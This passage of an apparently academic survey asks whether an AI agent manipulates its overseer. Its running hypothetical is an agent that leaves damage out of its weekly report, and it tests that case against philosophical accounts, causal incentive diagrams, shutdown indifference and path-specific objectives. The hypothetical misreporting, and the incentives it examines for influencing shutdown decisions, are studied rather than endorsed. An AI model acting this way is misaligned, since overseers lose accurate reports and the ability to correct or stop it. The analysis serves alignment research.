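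Marcia Baron supports the general requirement with the example of someone who apologises for having manipulated you but says that they didn't mean to and didn't realise they were doing it. This does sound strange, in a way that "I'm sorry I hurt you, I didn't mean to" does not. But in *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014), Baron holds that it is enough to aim at getting the other person to do something and to be reckless about the means, even without a plan to mislead. "Mens rea" is the criminal law term for a guilty state of mind, and in criminal law recklessness usually means going ahead despite a risk that one knows about. If Baron uses the word in that sense, someone can manipulate another person by going ahead despite seeing that the other person might reason badly, even without wanting them to.

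Kate Manne, in *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive* (2014), drops the awareness requirement as well. On this view, people can manipulate from motives that they don't recognise or would disown. For example, a mother might keep mentioning how quiet the house is since her son moved out. She sincerely denies that she wants him to feel guilty, but the remarks stop whenever he agrees to visit. She still has a motive that explains her remarks, even though she can't reliably report it.

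Klenk's account shifts attention from what manipulators want to what they fail to care about. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk defines manipulative action by two conditions:

1. The manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring it about.
2. The manipulator disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

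One of Klenk's cases against the trickery account is a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where pupils will take more of it. The manager isn't trying to make the pupils reason badly, and if they do choose for poor reasons, that is at most a side effect. Klenk still counts the arrangement as manipulative, because the manager chose it for its effect on what pupils eat and not because it shows them why they should eat better. The manager would have chosen it even if it had shown them no reasons at all. Klenk isn't necessarily criticizing the manager, since he thinks manipulation is often permissible.

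Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* treats the same idea as negligence and holds that manipulation can be unintentional, in a narrow sense of "unintentional". Klenk has in mind people who sulk, charm or apply pressure because they are consumed by a need to get what they want, without planning a scheme. They don't intend to mislead, but they are still trying to get something from somebody, so they still have the aim in the first condition.

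That article also states the account as two conditionals, and an influencer who violates either one is a manipulator. Roughly, the first is that the influencer would have picked a different method if this one had not revealed reasons, and the second is that the method does reveal them. Taken literally, the second implies that a teacher who works hard to explain a proof but leaves the class baffled has manipulated the class. This is probably not the intended result, since Klenk explains manipulation throughout as a lack of care, and the definition by aim and disregard avoids it.

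### Doing without intention altogether

Automated design is a harder case for the view that a manipulator needs an aim. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes a web designer who uses A/B testing, in which software shows two versions of a page to random visitors and keeps the one that performs better. The process can run automatically. A designer who only wants a good website can end up with one that tricks people into buying, though nobody intended to trick them. This is a good argument against requiring an intention to mislead, but a weaker one against requiring any aim, because, as Klenk points out, the designer did want to affect visitors and used the software to select the method.

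An earlier post from Cardiff University, which summarises the paper *Manipulative Machines*, goes further. In its main example, an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows users videos urging insurrection alongside advertisements for guns, because both fascinated and horrified users keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this. The post proposes that the algorithm itself manipulates these users, since it influences them by bypassing their rational decision-making.

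The obvious objection is that if manipulation doesn't need an intention, almost any influence would count. In the post's example, Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger at dinner who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger's face bypassed Daniel's rational decision-making, but the stranger did not manipulate him. To exclude such cases, *Manipulative Machines* adds that a feature's tendency to influence people in this way must partly explain why the feature is there. This condition covers the algorithm, which shows the videos partly because they keep people watching, but not the stranger, whose effect on Daniel doesn't explain why his face looks as it does.

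This reply rules out accidents without mentioning a mind. Klenk excludes them in a similar way, by counting only influence that aims at some goal, which may be a function. The function of a "watch next video" button, for example, is to keep people watching, whatever anyone intends. On this reading, Klenk's account requires no mental state, though the influence must still have a goal.

### Verdicts on the three reports

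The verdicts below concern one effect, the overseer's decision to let the agent keep running.

| Account | Incomplete report | True argument | Chance phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trickery (Noggle) | No. The overseer's mistake is a side effect, not something the agent attempts. | No. It draws attention to something true and relevant. | No. There is no attempt to mislead. |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No, if exploiting a weakness requires an aim. Otherwise arguably yes. | No. The influence is in the open. | No, if exploiting a weakness requires an aim. Otherwise arguably yes. |
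| Aim plus recklessness (Baron) | No. The agent may be reckless, but it wants nothing from the decision. | No. It wants nothing from the decision. |
| Unrecognised motive (Manne) | No. There is no motive regarding the decision for the agent to overlook. | No. There is no such motive. | No. There is no such motive. |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | No, for the decision. Possibly yes, for what the overseer believes about the project. | No. The agent does not aim at the decision. | No. The effect is an accident. |
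| Intention-free (*Manipulative Machines*) | No. The time saved explains the omission, and its effect on the reader does not. | No. It engages the overseer's reasoning. | No. The effect does not explain the wording. |

Surprisingly, the column for the incomplete report shows that even the more permissive accounts don't count the agent as manipulative, although it knowingly leaves its overseer with a false picture. Baron, Manne and Klenk relax the requirements on the manipulator's awareness or attitude to the means, but they all still require an aim at some effect on the other person. A properly shutdown-indifferent objective removes that aim where shutdown is concerned. *Manipulative Machines* instead requires that the behaviour be explained in terms of influence, but here the explanation is that the agent saves ten minutes.

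These verdicts depend on the agent having no such motive. A trained system might have one that we couldn't learn about from its designers or its stated objective, much as the mother has a motive she would deny. Thinking about cases can't settle whether the system has such a motive.

Small changes to the case also change whether the omission counts as manipulation. If the agent leaves out the damage to get more server time approved, Noggle, Baron and Klenk would all call that manipulation. If people had graded reports during training and given higher marks to the ones that reassured them, that effect on readers would help explain why the agent omits faults. *Manipulative Machines* would then count the omission as manipulation, provided that withholding a fact bypasses someone's reasoning. That is debatable, since an overseer can reason well from an incomplete report.

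The verdict on the true argument changes if an ordinary agent, which wants to keep running, sends it. Jongepier and Klenk discuss a case, also from Gorin, of a politician who wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about the environment. Noggle's account does not count this as manipulation, because the politician gives people good reasons for a true conclusion. Klenk does count it, because the politician chose the arguments for their effect and would have dropped them if something else had worked better. An ordinary agent that mentions the two thousand invoices only because this will keep it running is in the same position as the politician.

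Klenk's verdict is hard to accept from the overseer's side. The overseer asked a question, got a correct and relevant answer, and would have wanted to hear it whatever the agent's motive was. In its defense, the verdict describes the agent rather than this particular answer. An agent that picks arguments because they work will use a bad one if it works better, and an overseer has good reason to want to know that.

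### Indifference to shutdown and indifference to reasons

In later work, Klenk calls carelessness "indifference", to avoid suggesting that manipulators are lazy. The shutdown literature uses the word in a different sense, so a shutdown-indifferent agent is not a manipulator by definition. Such an agent does not care which decision the overseer makes, whereas Klenk's manipulator does not care whether the means of influence gives the other person reasons.

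In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk rejects defining manipulation as not caring whether the outcome is reasonable for the other person. On Klenk's view, someone who takes care over how they influence others is not manipulating them just by being unconcerned about the result. For example, a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine can avoid manipulating people without caring about the goals of everyone who walks past.

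Caring about the outcome of a decision is separate from caring whether the people making it have the relevant evidence. A judge summing up for a jury may have no preference about the verdict and still take great care to present the relevant evidence. A defence lawyer may badly want an acquittal but be willing to win it only with evidence that the jurors can weigh. A bored judge who skips half the evidence to get home early cares about neither the verdict nor what the jurors have to go on. Shutdown indifference rules out a motive like the lawyer's, but the agent could resemble either judge.

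The agent that sends the incomplete report resembles the bored judge. Its objective gives no value to the overseer's understanding, so it would not have changed the report even if the report had been less informative. The agent therefore meets Klenk's condition of disregarding reasons. This does not result from the way its objective balances shutdown against continued running, because a designer can add a reward for disclosing faults and leave the agent just as indifferent to shutdown.

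It is less certain whether such a reward would make the agent careful in Klenk's sense. Klenk says that manipulators often reveal reasons when this is the best way to get what they want, but never as an end in itself. An agent rewarded for filling in a box marked "known faults" would be giving reasons for the sake of the reward. If the designers could write the overseer's understanding directly into the objective, the agent would care about it as much as it cares about anything, but that understanding is harder to specify than a box on a form.

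Whether the incomplete report meets Klenk's other condition, the aim at an effect, depends on why the agent writes it. If the agent writes the report only because it has to file one, it isn't trying to make the overseer do, think or feel anything, so it is careless but not manipulative. If it writes the report to get the overseer to believe that the migration is on schedule, it has the aim, and its carelessness makes it a manipulator with respect to that belief, but not with respect to the resulting decision about shutdown.

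Reading aims as functions doesn't quite resolve this. A weekly report's function is to inform its reader, so as a means of influence its function is to reveal reasons, and it should pass Klenk's test. But the function of the omission is to save time. The verdict depends on whether the "means" is the report or the omission, and Klenk's definition leaves open how finely to divide means.

### Whether a machine can be careless

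Words like "careless" and "negligent" normally compare what somebody did with what they ought to have done. A storm that floods a cellar isn't negligent, because storms have no duties. Klenk says that manipulators violate a norm of care that applies to dealings between people. If so, a machine can manipulate only if that norm, or one like it, applies to the machine too.

One could argue that the agent isn't careless, because duties apply only to those who can understand and follow them. On this view, the careless party is the company that let the agent report on its own work without checking. Cardiff University's post on *Manipulative Machines* calls the algorithm the manipulator, but it too places the duty to take precautions on the companies that release such systems.

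Klenk sometimes uses carelessness to identify manipulation before judging whether it is wrong, as in *(Online) Manipulation*. The test is then whether the influencer chose a method because it reveals reasons, and a machine can fail that test whether or not it has duties. But without the norm, the definition covers a great deal. Someone who dresses well to impress a job interview panel usually picks the suit because it will work, not because it gives the panel reasons. Klenk uses this example to show influence that does not look like manipulation, yet the indifference criterion seems to include it. Klenk also concedes that the criterion might make all generative AI manipulative, which would erase the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

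The reply about accidents therefore answers only part of the worry that too much will count as manipulation. It excludes Daniel's stranger and the chance phrasing, but not influence that has a goal and works without giving reasons, which is extremely common. An account of manipulation still has to separate the interview suit from the incomplete report, and the natural way to do this is by what the other person was owed. An overseer who must decide from the report alone is entitled to know about the deleted addresses, whereas an interview panel isn't entitled to see the applicant badly dressed.

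Such a standard can come from a role instead of a moral duty. Brakes or a report can be substandard without being to blame. Soares and colleagues already set a standard of this kind for corrigible agents when they ask them to repair broken safety measures or at least tell the programmers. If "careless" means falling short of what the job of reporting requires, then we can call a machine careless without deciding whether it is responsible for anything. But someone has to specify what the job requires, and a poor specification will make the verdict unreliable.

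### A manipulated overseer without a manipulator

Most of these accounts describe the influencer. Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, asks instead what it is to be manipulated, and proposes that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello's belief about his wife would still be flawed in the same way, so Klenk concludes that technology without intentions can manipulate a person. The words "in the right way" exclude cases like that of a hostage who finds a piano in the cellar and grows to love playing it. The kidnapping helped cause the love of music, but nobody would call that love manipulated.

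On this view, the overseer's decision to let the agent continue might be manipulated even though the agent did not act manipulatively. The overseer was entitled to hear about the damage but did not, and would otherwise have decided differently.

It is hard to say what makes this an injustice. If the agent had sent a full report and a mail server had lost the page about the damage, the overseer would have missed the same fact and made the same decision, but that looks like bad luck. Klenk accepts a similar point about Othello, who would be mistaken but not manipulated if his belief had come from a bad dream. If only the agent's omission wronged the overseer, the most likely reason is that the agent had the information and its job included passing it on, which again relies on a standard for reports.

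### Keeping the concept or changing it

*Manipulative Machines* presents a choice between two approaches. The conservative approach is to keep the present concept of manipulation and try to show that machines fall under it. The revisionary approach is to work out what the concept is needed for and change it to suit. The summary from Cardiff University has elements of both. It treats talk of manipulative algorithms as literally true, but some of its reasons for repairing an intention-free concept are practical, such as placing responsibility for harm and preventing some of it. Klenk describes a similar choice about whether to judge a concept only by whether it captures all and only the cases of manipulation, or also by the effects of using it. Klenk leaves open how much weight those effects should have.

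The conservative approach needs fairly stable judgements about cases, and there is reason to doubt that we have them. Jongepier and Klenk warn that the intuitions in this literature may be peculiar to philosophers from rich Western countries, and that manipulation may have clear central cases but no set of conditions that all cases share. In an unpublished experiment that Klenk describes, participants agreed that stories such as Othello's involved manipulation but disagreed about whether this was because the victim was deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. Agreement on Othello doesn't help much with the incomplete report, which involves an omission and a misled person but no clear manipulator like Iago. The accounts agree most about accidents, since almost nobody wants the chance phrasing to count as manipulation.

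Overseers have at least two purposes for a revised concept of manipulation, and these call for different concepts. An overseer may want to know whether a report was good enough to base a decision on. The agent's intention makes no difference to that, so a concept without intention would do. But an overseer may also want to predict what the agent will do when circumstances change, which depends heavily on the agent's aim. In the earlier example, swapping the chances of shutdown changed the ordinary agent's report but not the indifferent agent's.

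Revising the concept of manipulation also wouldn't change the wording of Soares and colleagues' condition, which forbids only attempts to manipulate. Even if everyone agreed to call the incomplete report manipulation, the agent would not have attempted to manipulate anyone, so it would still satisfy the condition as worded.

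## Causal accounts that put incentives in place of intention

Most philosophical accounts of manipulation require the influencer to aim at some effect on the other person, but it is hard to establish what a machine aims at. Researchers at DeepMind and several universities have developed a substitute for aims that designers can identify from a diagram. They set out what an agent can affect and what its objective rewards, then work out which parts of the world the agent would gain by controlling. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that this analysis does not require a full understanding of the system's inner workings.

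### The Friday report as a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a causal influence diagram as a set of variables connected by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow runs from a variable to something it directly affects. Some variables are decisions the agent makes, some are utilities it tries to maximize, and the rest describe the world. Utilities have no arrows leading out of them. An arrow into a decision comes from something the agent knows when it decides. Analysts had long used similar diagrams to help people make decisions, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a system will do after training on an objective.

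For an ordinary agent, which scores nothing if the overseer shuts it down, the Friday report has this diagram:

- Damage → Report → Overseer's beliefs → Shutdown decision → Task score
- Report → Time left for the migration → Task score

The report is the agent's decision and the task score is its utility. The agent knows about the damage when it writes the report. The report affects the score through what the overseer believes and then decides, and through how many minutes are left for moving records.

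### The test for an incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can change its utility by way of that variable. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the exact definition. Take an optimal policy, which is a rule for making decisions that gives the highest expected utility, U. Let X be the variable and d some other decision the agent could have made. Now suppose that the agent keeps to its policy, but that X alone takes the value it would have had after d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

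E[U, with X as it would be after d] ≠ E[U],

where both expected values are conditional on what the agent knows.

In the earlier example, the ordinary agent did best by sending the incomplete report, which gave it a 0.9 chance of scoring 10.1, or 9.09 on average. If the overseer had decided as they would after a full report, the agent would have had only a 0.4 chance of continuing, and its average score would have been 4.04. Because these averages differ, the ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on the shutdown decision. A shutdown-indifferent agent scores 10.1 either way, so it has no such incentive. It does have an instrumental control incentive on the time left, because it would score only 10.0 if the incomplete report took as long to write as the full one.

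Under an older definition, an agent had an incentive on any variable that it would benefit from being able to set directly. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. The newer definition covers only changes that the agent's decision can produce.

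Designers often lack numbers like these, but they may know which variables affect which. Carey proves that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that variable, to its utility. Here "allows" means that at least one choice of numbers creates the incentive, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't confirm one. For example, if the overseer were equally likely to stop the agent after either report, the chain through the shutdown decision would remain, but the agent would have no incentive to control that decision.

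### Formal definitions of intent

Unlike an intention, which is supposed to be a fact about the agent, an incentive is a fact about the agent's situation. Carroll and colleagues summarise two attempts to define intention for machines. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) say, roughly, that an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no better option according to its own utility function and model of the world. Ashton (2022), drawing on criminal law, says that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

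Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, both database agents intend to send the incomplete report. Under Ashton's, the ordinary agent also intends the overseer to let it continue, provided it foresees the report's effect. The indifferent agent doesn't intend this even if it foresees the effect equally well, because it gains nothing from continuing.

Applying either definition requires knowing the agent's utility function and its model of the world, and Ashton's also requires evidence of what the system can foresee and observe. In a language model, any model of the world is implicit in the network and hard to extract. Carroll and colleagues therefore also consider a behavioural approach, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, who define agents roughly as systems that would adapt if their actions affected the world differently. Changes in behaviour that maintain a system's influence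 on a person suggest planning. Swapping the chances of shutdown after the two reports was an experiment of this kind, and only the ordinary agent adapted.

The guaranteed-outcome test is also based on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work. In its simple form, it missed the ordinary agent's motive to stay running. The full definition in Carey's thesis avoids this by guaranteeing several outcomes together. Under that definition, the agent intends every outcome in a set if guaranteeing the whole set would make a rejected option at least as good as the chosen one, and guaranteeing only part of it would not.

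To remove the reason for choosing the incomplete report, the guarantee has to raise the full report's score to 9.09 for the ordinary agent and 10.1 for the indifferent one, as calculated below.

| What the agent gets even if it sends the full report | Ordinary agent's score | Indifferent agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| The time saved | 4.04 | 10.1 |
| The lower chance of shutdown | 9.0 | 10.0 |
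| Both | 9.09 | 10.1 |

The ordinary agent needs both guarantees, so it intends both to save time and to make shutdown less likely. The indifferent agent needs only the guarantee about time, so it intends to save time and has no intention about shutdown.

Intentions in this sense have the same graphical test as incentives, but an agent can have one without the other. Carey evaluates incentives in a model of the real situation, and intentions in a model of what the agent believes. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that its overseer shuts down any agent whose report runs over a page. If it cuts its reports short in order to keep running, it has an intention with no corresponding incentive. An agent that has never noticed that reassuring reports keep it running has the incentive without the intention.

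### Four axes of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which notions of manipulation vary: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. For harm, they cite a definition under which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off overall without it.

They argue that an incentive to influence people isn't sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. For instance, its training may settle on another strategy that works tolerably well. They argue that an incentive isn't necessary either, since a network with random initial settings could behave in a maximally manipulative way before any training, though the probability is extremely low.

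Leaving intent out of the definition causes a different problem. Suppose manipulation were any covert, harmful behaviour that a system had an incentive to perform. Systems in training often try random actions to learn what happens. If one of these actions were covert, harmful and rewarding, it would count as manipulation, although the system seems to have done it by accident. Carroll and colleagues conclude such a definition is somewhat too lax.

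These arguments are in tension. The untrained network and the exploring system both act by chance. If chance behaviour isn't manipulation, the untrained network is not an example of manipulation without an incentive. One could say that it produces the effects of manipulation without manipulating anybody, but then the example shows only that those effects don't depend on incentives.

The incomplete report is harder to classify than either of these accidents. Carroll and colleagues want intent to distinguish random behaviour from a "deliberate, systematic pattern". The indifferent agent would leave out the damage every week that there was any, which would mislead the overseer in the same direction each time. This pattern is systematic, but it is not deliberate with respect to shutdown.

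*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) combines three of the axes into a test for purposeful manipulation. A system meets the test if it gains reward when it aims for an outcome through an action people are largely unaware of. The indifferent agent does not meet the test where shutdown is concerned, because it gains no reward from the overseer's decision.

### A verdict that depends on the variable

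Carey and Everitt draw a causally indifferent agent as a diagram with two rows, one for the world and one for the agent's objective. The report still affects the overseer's decision in the world, but in the row the agent uses to evaluate its plans, the shutdown instruction is set by hand, so no arrow leads to it from the report. This breaks the causal chain through the shutdown decision and removes the agent's incentive to influence that decision.

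Carey and Everitt use the same diagram for utility indifference. The diagram is accurate only if learning that nobody pressed the button would tell the agent nothing about its task. Otherwise the agent can still manage the news, as it did with the coin, because an observation can be evidence about its causes as well as its effects.

The cut leaves any other chain in place. Suppose again that the agent gains when the overseer approves more server time, and that approval is worth 2 points. The diagram gains another line:

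- Report → Overseer's beliefs → Server time → Task score

If the chance of approval is 0.9 after the incomplete report and 0.3 after the full one, the indifferent agent scores 10.1 + 1.8 = 11.9 for the incomplete report and 10.0 + 0.6 = 10.6 for the full one. If it sent the incomplete report but the overseer believed what they would have believed after reading the full one, it would score 10.7. So the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's beliefs but none on the shutdown decision that those beliefs determine. Whether it has an incentive to influence the overseer depends on whether a designer asks about the beliefs or the decision.

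Whether an agent has an incentive to influence a belief also depends on how finely the designer divides up the beliefs. An overseer might approve server time based only on whether the migration is on schedule, and decide about shutdown based on whether the records are intact. In a diagram with a separate variable for each belief, the agent has an incentive to influence the belief about the schedule but not the one about the records, even though the same smooth paragraph from the agent can produce both. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the right variables are often unclear, and that the boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences is hard to draw. They add that an AI may represent the world in quite different terms from ours, so that its planning doesn't look like planning to influence anybody's mind even when that is the result.

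Carey's thesis includes a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable whether this helps the agent or is just a side effect. This comes closer to what an overseer needs to know about the incomplete report. But it drops the distinction between influence that helps the agent and influence that is a side effect, which made instrumental control incentives a plausible replacement for intention.

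### What the agent aims at and what its training favoured

A training process can have an incentive that the agent it produces lacks. Suppose people graded thousands of weekly reports during training and gave higher marks to the ones that reassured them. The causal diagram of the training process would have a chain from the wording, through the graders' beliefs, to the mark. Each round of training would shift the agent towards reassuring wording.

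Suppose the finished agent plans its work with a shutdown-indifferent objective but phrases its reports out of habits acquired in training. In its own diagram, no chain leads from the wording through the overseer's beliefs to the task score, so it has neither an incentive nor an intention to reassure the overseer. Its reports still do so, because training favored reassuring wording.

People can be in the same position. A call centre might record how many customers cancel after hearing each of several scripts, and keep the script with the fewest cancellations. A clerk who is paid by the hour reads it to customers without caring whether they cancel. If we looked only at the clerk's pay, we would find no incentive to keep customers. But the script's effect on them is no accident, because the company chose the script for that effect.

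Two experiments could distinguish a trained habit from an aim. The first changes how overseers react to the agent's reports, without retraining the agent. An agent that aims to keep running and can learn about the change should adapt its reports. The second retrains the agent with graders who react differently, for example by giving low marks to reports that sound too confident. If only retraining changes the reports, their reassuring tone comes from selection during training.

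Carroll and colleagues give reasons to think that selection of this kind happens. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because an authoritative tone fooled the people who graded their answers. A company that keeps retraining and adjusting its recommender systems may select for long-term manipulative strategies that raise profits, even if each model only optimises a short-term measure. But systems that perform perfectly in training sometimes pursue a different goal in a new environment, so the diagram of the training process doesn't settle what the finished agent aims at either.

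The literature uses "incentive" in two senses. Carroll and colleagues apply the word to training, while Soares and colleagues' requirement concerns the agent's own utility function. Making that utility function indifferent to shutdown meets the requirement, but does not remove any habits of reassurance the agent learned from graders' marks.

### Removing an incentive with a path-specific objective

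Causal indifference protects one variable, the shutdown instruction. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea to any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. People's political views are an example, since it may be unethical to specify which views a system should promote. In other cases the law forbids deliberate influence, as with share prices, or the designers want to keep roles separate, much as we ask judges to apply the law without regard to the political consequences. An overseer's judgement about shutdown seems delicate for this last reason, because it is supposed to be a check on the agent.

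A path-specific objective scores an action only by the effects that don't pass through the delicate state. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a default action and work out what the delicate state would be after it.
2. For each available action, calculate the reward that it would bring if the delicate state were still as it would be after the default.
3. Take the action with the highest result.

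The agent's choice doesn't affect the value it uses for the delicate state, so the agent can't gain by changing that state. An agent with a path-specific objective has no reason either to change the overseer's beliefs or to preserve them, whereas a penalty for changing people's minds would give it a reason to stop the overseer from learning anything new.

A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) illustrates the benefit. A website suggests five posts in a row, and a visitor who doesn't click leaves. Visitors have a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but that post changes their opinion of pandas, so they click on every panda post after it. Five panda posts bring 2 clicks on average and five cat posts bring about 0.97, so an agent that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the agent ignores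 its effect on opinions, it expects only about 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, and it shows cats.

In the server-time example, the designers could treat the overseer's beliefs as the delicate state and the full report as the default. The agent then calculates as if the chance of approval were 0.3 whichever report it sends. The incomplete report scores 10.1 + 0.6 = 10.7, and the full report still scores 10.6. This objective removes the 1.2 points the agent would have gained by misleading the overseer, but the agent still sends the incomplete report because it scores 0.1 higher.

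Farquhar and colleagues say that such an agent may still affect the delicate state systematically as a side effect. Their method is safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that undirected side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. A single harmful side effect shows that a state isn't stable. Proving stability is much harder, and they describe stability as an empirical matter of degree. In their own simulation of a recommender system, even random recommendations changed users' preferences.

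They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions. The overseer in the Friday example has only the report to go on. If the agent leaves out the billing addresses, which takes no skill or plan, no other source will mention them. The overseer's beliefs could become more stable if somebody else inspected a sample of the records, but this would change the overseer's situation, not the agent's objective.

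The calculation also needs an estimate of what the overseer would have believed after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the state normally develops, or freezing the state at its present value. Each method removes the incentive, provided the estimate doesn't depend on what the agent does. But beliefs are hard to observe, and beyond a single time step, no experiment can establish the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise unless further assumptions are made.

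### Variables that move together

Armstrong and Gorman describe a failure more serious than an ordinary side effect. In their example, a mobile game's software picks opponents for new players. A new player who loses to a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon may credit the weapon for the win and buy one. To prevent this, the designers have the software predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

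This works if the software is choosing between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better in play. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful, but only the match with the flashy sword distorts the ranking. With the ranking held fixed, the software gains nothing by showing the player the flashy sword.

Holding the player's ranking of weapons fixed can fail if the expensive weapon is a mace. Losing to a mace raises the player's opinion of maces and teaches the player how to use one. The software then has to predict what a player would buy after learning to use a mace without coming to value it more, and its data include no such player. The data fit equally well with players buying the weapon they rank highest or the weapon they have learned to use. If the software has learned the rule about use, holding the ranking fixed makes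 no difference, and the software continues to match new players against the mace. Any real players who learned to use a mace without valuing it more would probably be unusual, such as an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks.

The software has no instrumental control incentive on the ranking, yet it behaves as if it were trying to distort the ranking. One of the researchers behind the incentive diagrams agreed, in a comment on the post, that a system can still influence a variable on which it has no control incentive. The group had added "instrumental" to the term to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Carey and colleagues had also warned that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can serve as its proxy.

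The same thing could happen with the Friday report. Suppose the designers treat the overseer's trust in the agent as the delicate state, and the agent predicts approvals of server time as if that trust had stayed at last week's level. In past data, smooth reports both raised the overseer's trust and led them to expect an early finish. If the agent has learned to predict approvals from the expected finish date, it will keep writing smooth reports, and the overseer's trust will keep rising.

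A diagram that included the expected finish date would show an incentive on that variable, so a designer who thought to include it could find the problem and cut that path too. According to another comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, each further cut makes the game software worse at choosing opponents who lead to purchases, until picking opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result.

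Random opponents might be acceptable in a game, but a weekly report is meant to change what the overseer believes. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that software that chooses maths exercises would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe. An agent whose objective ignores the overseer's beliefs has no incentive to mislead the overseer, but it also has no incentive to mention the billing addresses.

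## Definitions by function or effect, in research and in law

An overseer who has acted on the incomplete report may care more about how it affected the decision than about what the agent stood to gain from it. Functional definitions of manipulation start from that concern and classify an influence by how it works on a person, or by its effect on the person, without mentioning the influencer's mental states. They seem to suit an agent with no aim regarding shutdown, though some of them reintroduce the aim under another name, and the others need a standard for how the overseer should have decided.

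### Bypassed deliberation, plus a benefit

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, wrote a definition for systems that act only by producing text. A system's communication is manipulative if a person registers something from it and responds in a way that meets two conditions:

1. The response benefits the system.
2. The response happens because the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation, because the person adopted a faulty mental state, or because the person faces a cost from the system for not doing what it says.

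The second condition joins three philosophical accounts with "or" because each alone fails to cover some forms of manipulation. An account based on trickery, for example, does not cover charm or emotional blackmail.

Kenton and colleagues adapt their definition of deception from research on animal signals. Deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant a certain thing, but that thing is false. The biologists' original definition excluded withheld signals because nobody expects cooperation from animals that are fighting or choosing mates. Kenton and colleagues include them because people do want cooperation from an AI system. Under their definition, leaving out a paragraph about billing addresses can be deceptive.

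Neither definition requires intent, which Kenton and colleagues consider hard to ascribe to existing systems and possibly to future ones. The benefit condition is meant to separate manipulation and deception from error. Errors have many causes, including chance, but designers have some control over what benefits a system. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey that also builds on signalling theory, still uses the condition, describing deception as inducing false beliefs "to secure self-beneficial outcomes".

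The incomplete report meets the second condition because it leaves the overseer with a faulty belief, but it fails the first because the indifferent agent gains nothing from the overseer's decision. In the earlier figures, the report was worth 10.1 to the agent whether or not the overseer stopped it. Shutdown indifference removes the benefit just as it removes the aim, so Kenton and colleagues' definition treats the report as an error.

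This error is odd, though, because Kenton and colleagues wanted the benefit condition to pick out systematic manipulation that the objective incentivizes. The omission is both systematic and incentivized, but its effect on the overseer doesn't benefit the agent.

The result could depend on what "benefit" means. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring it by the training objective, or by the goal the system seems to pursue in unfamiliar conditions. If graders gave higher marks to reports that reassured them, reassuring them benefited the system during training. But the system stopped receiving reward when training ended, so the overseer's decision on Friday doesn't add to it.

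The true argument is not manipulative under this definition, even if an ordinary agent makes it to keep running. The overseer thinks about a correct and relevant fact, and the missing invoices are a result of stopping the work, not a penalty imposed by the agent. If the agent threatened to delete the invoices unless it could continue, that would be pressure.

### Where the statement leads the reader

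In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) drops the benefit condition. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what that person would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". It is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the person's beliefs about that question further from what they would endorse under those conditions. People are in semi-ideal conditions when they have all the available relevant information and enough time to think it over, given the difficulty of the question.

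Tarsney keeps these conditions modest so that it is feasible to put real people in roughly that situation and see what they decide. The conditions don't require people to reason well or draw the right conclusions from the information.

The argument for ignoring mental states is practical, since a system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Tarsney allows that intent might help with prediction, because a system that intends to deceive may do so in a wider range of circumstances. Under the definition from Carroll and colleagues, a manipulative system acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone. Tarsney objects that a system can push people consistently in one direction without acting as if it were pursuing any coherent set of incentives.

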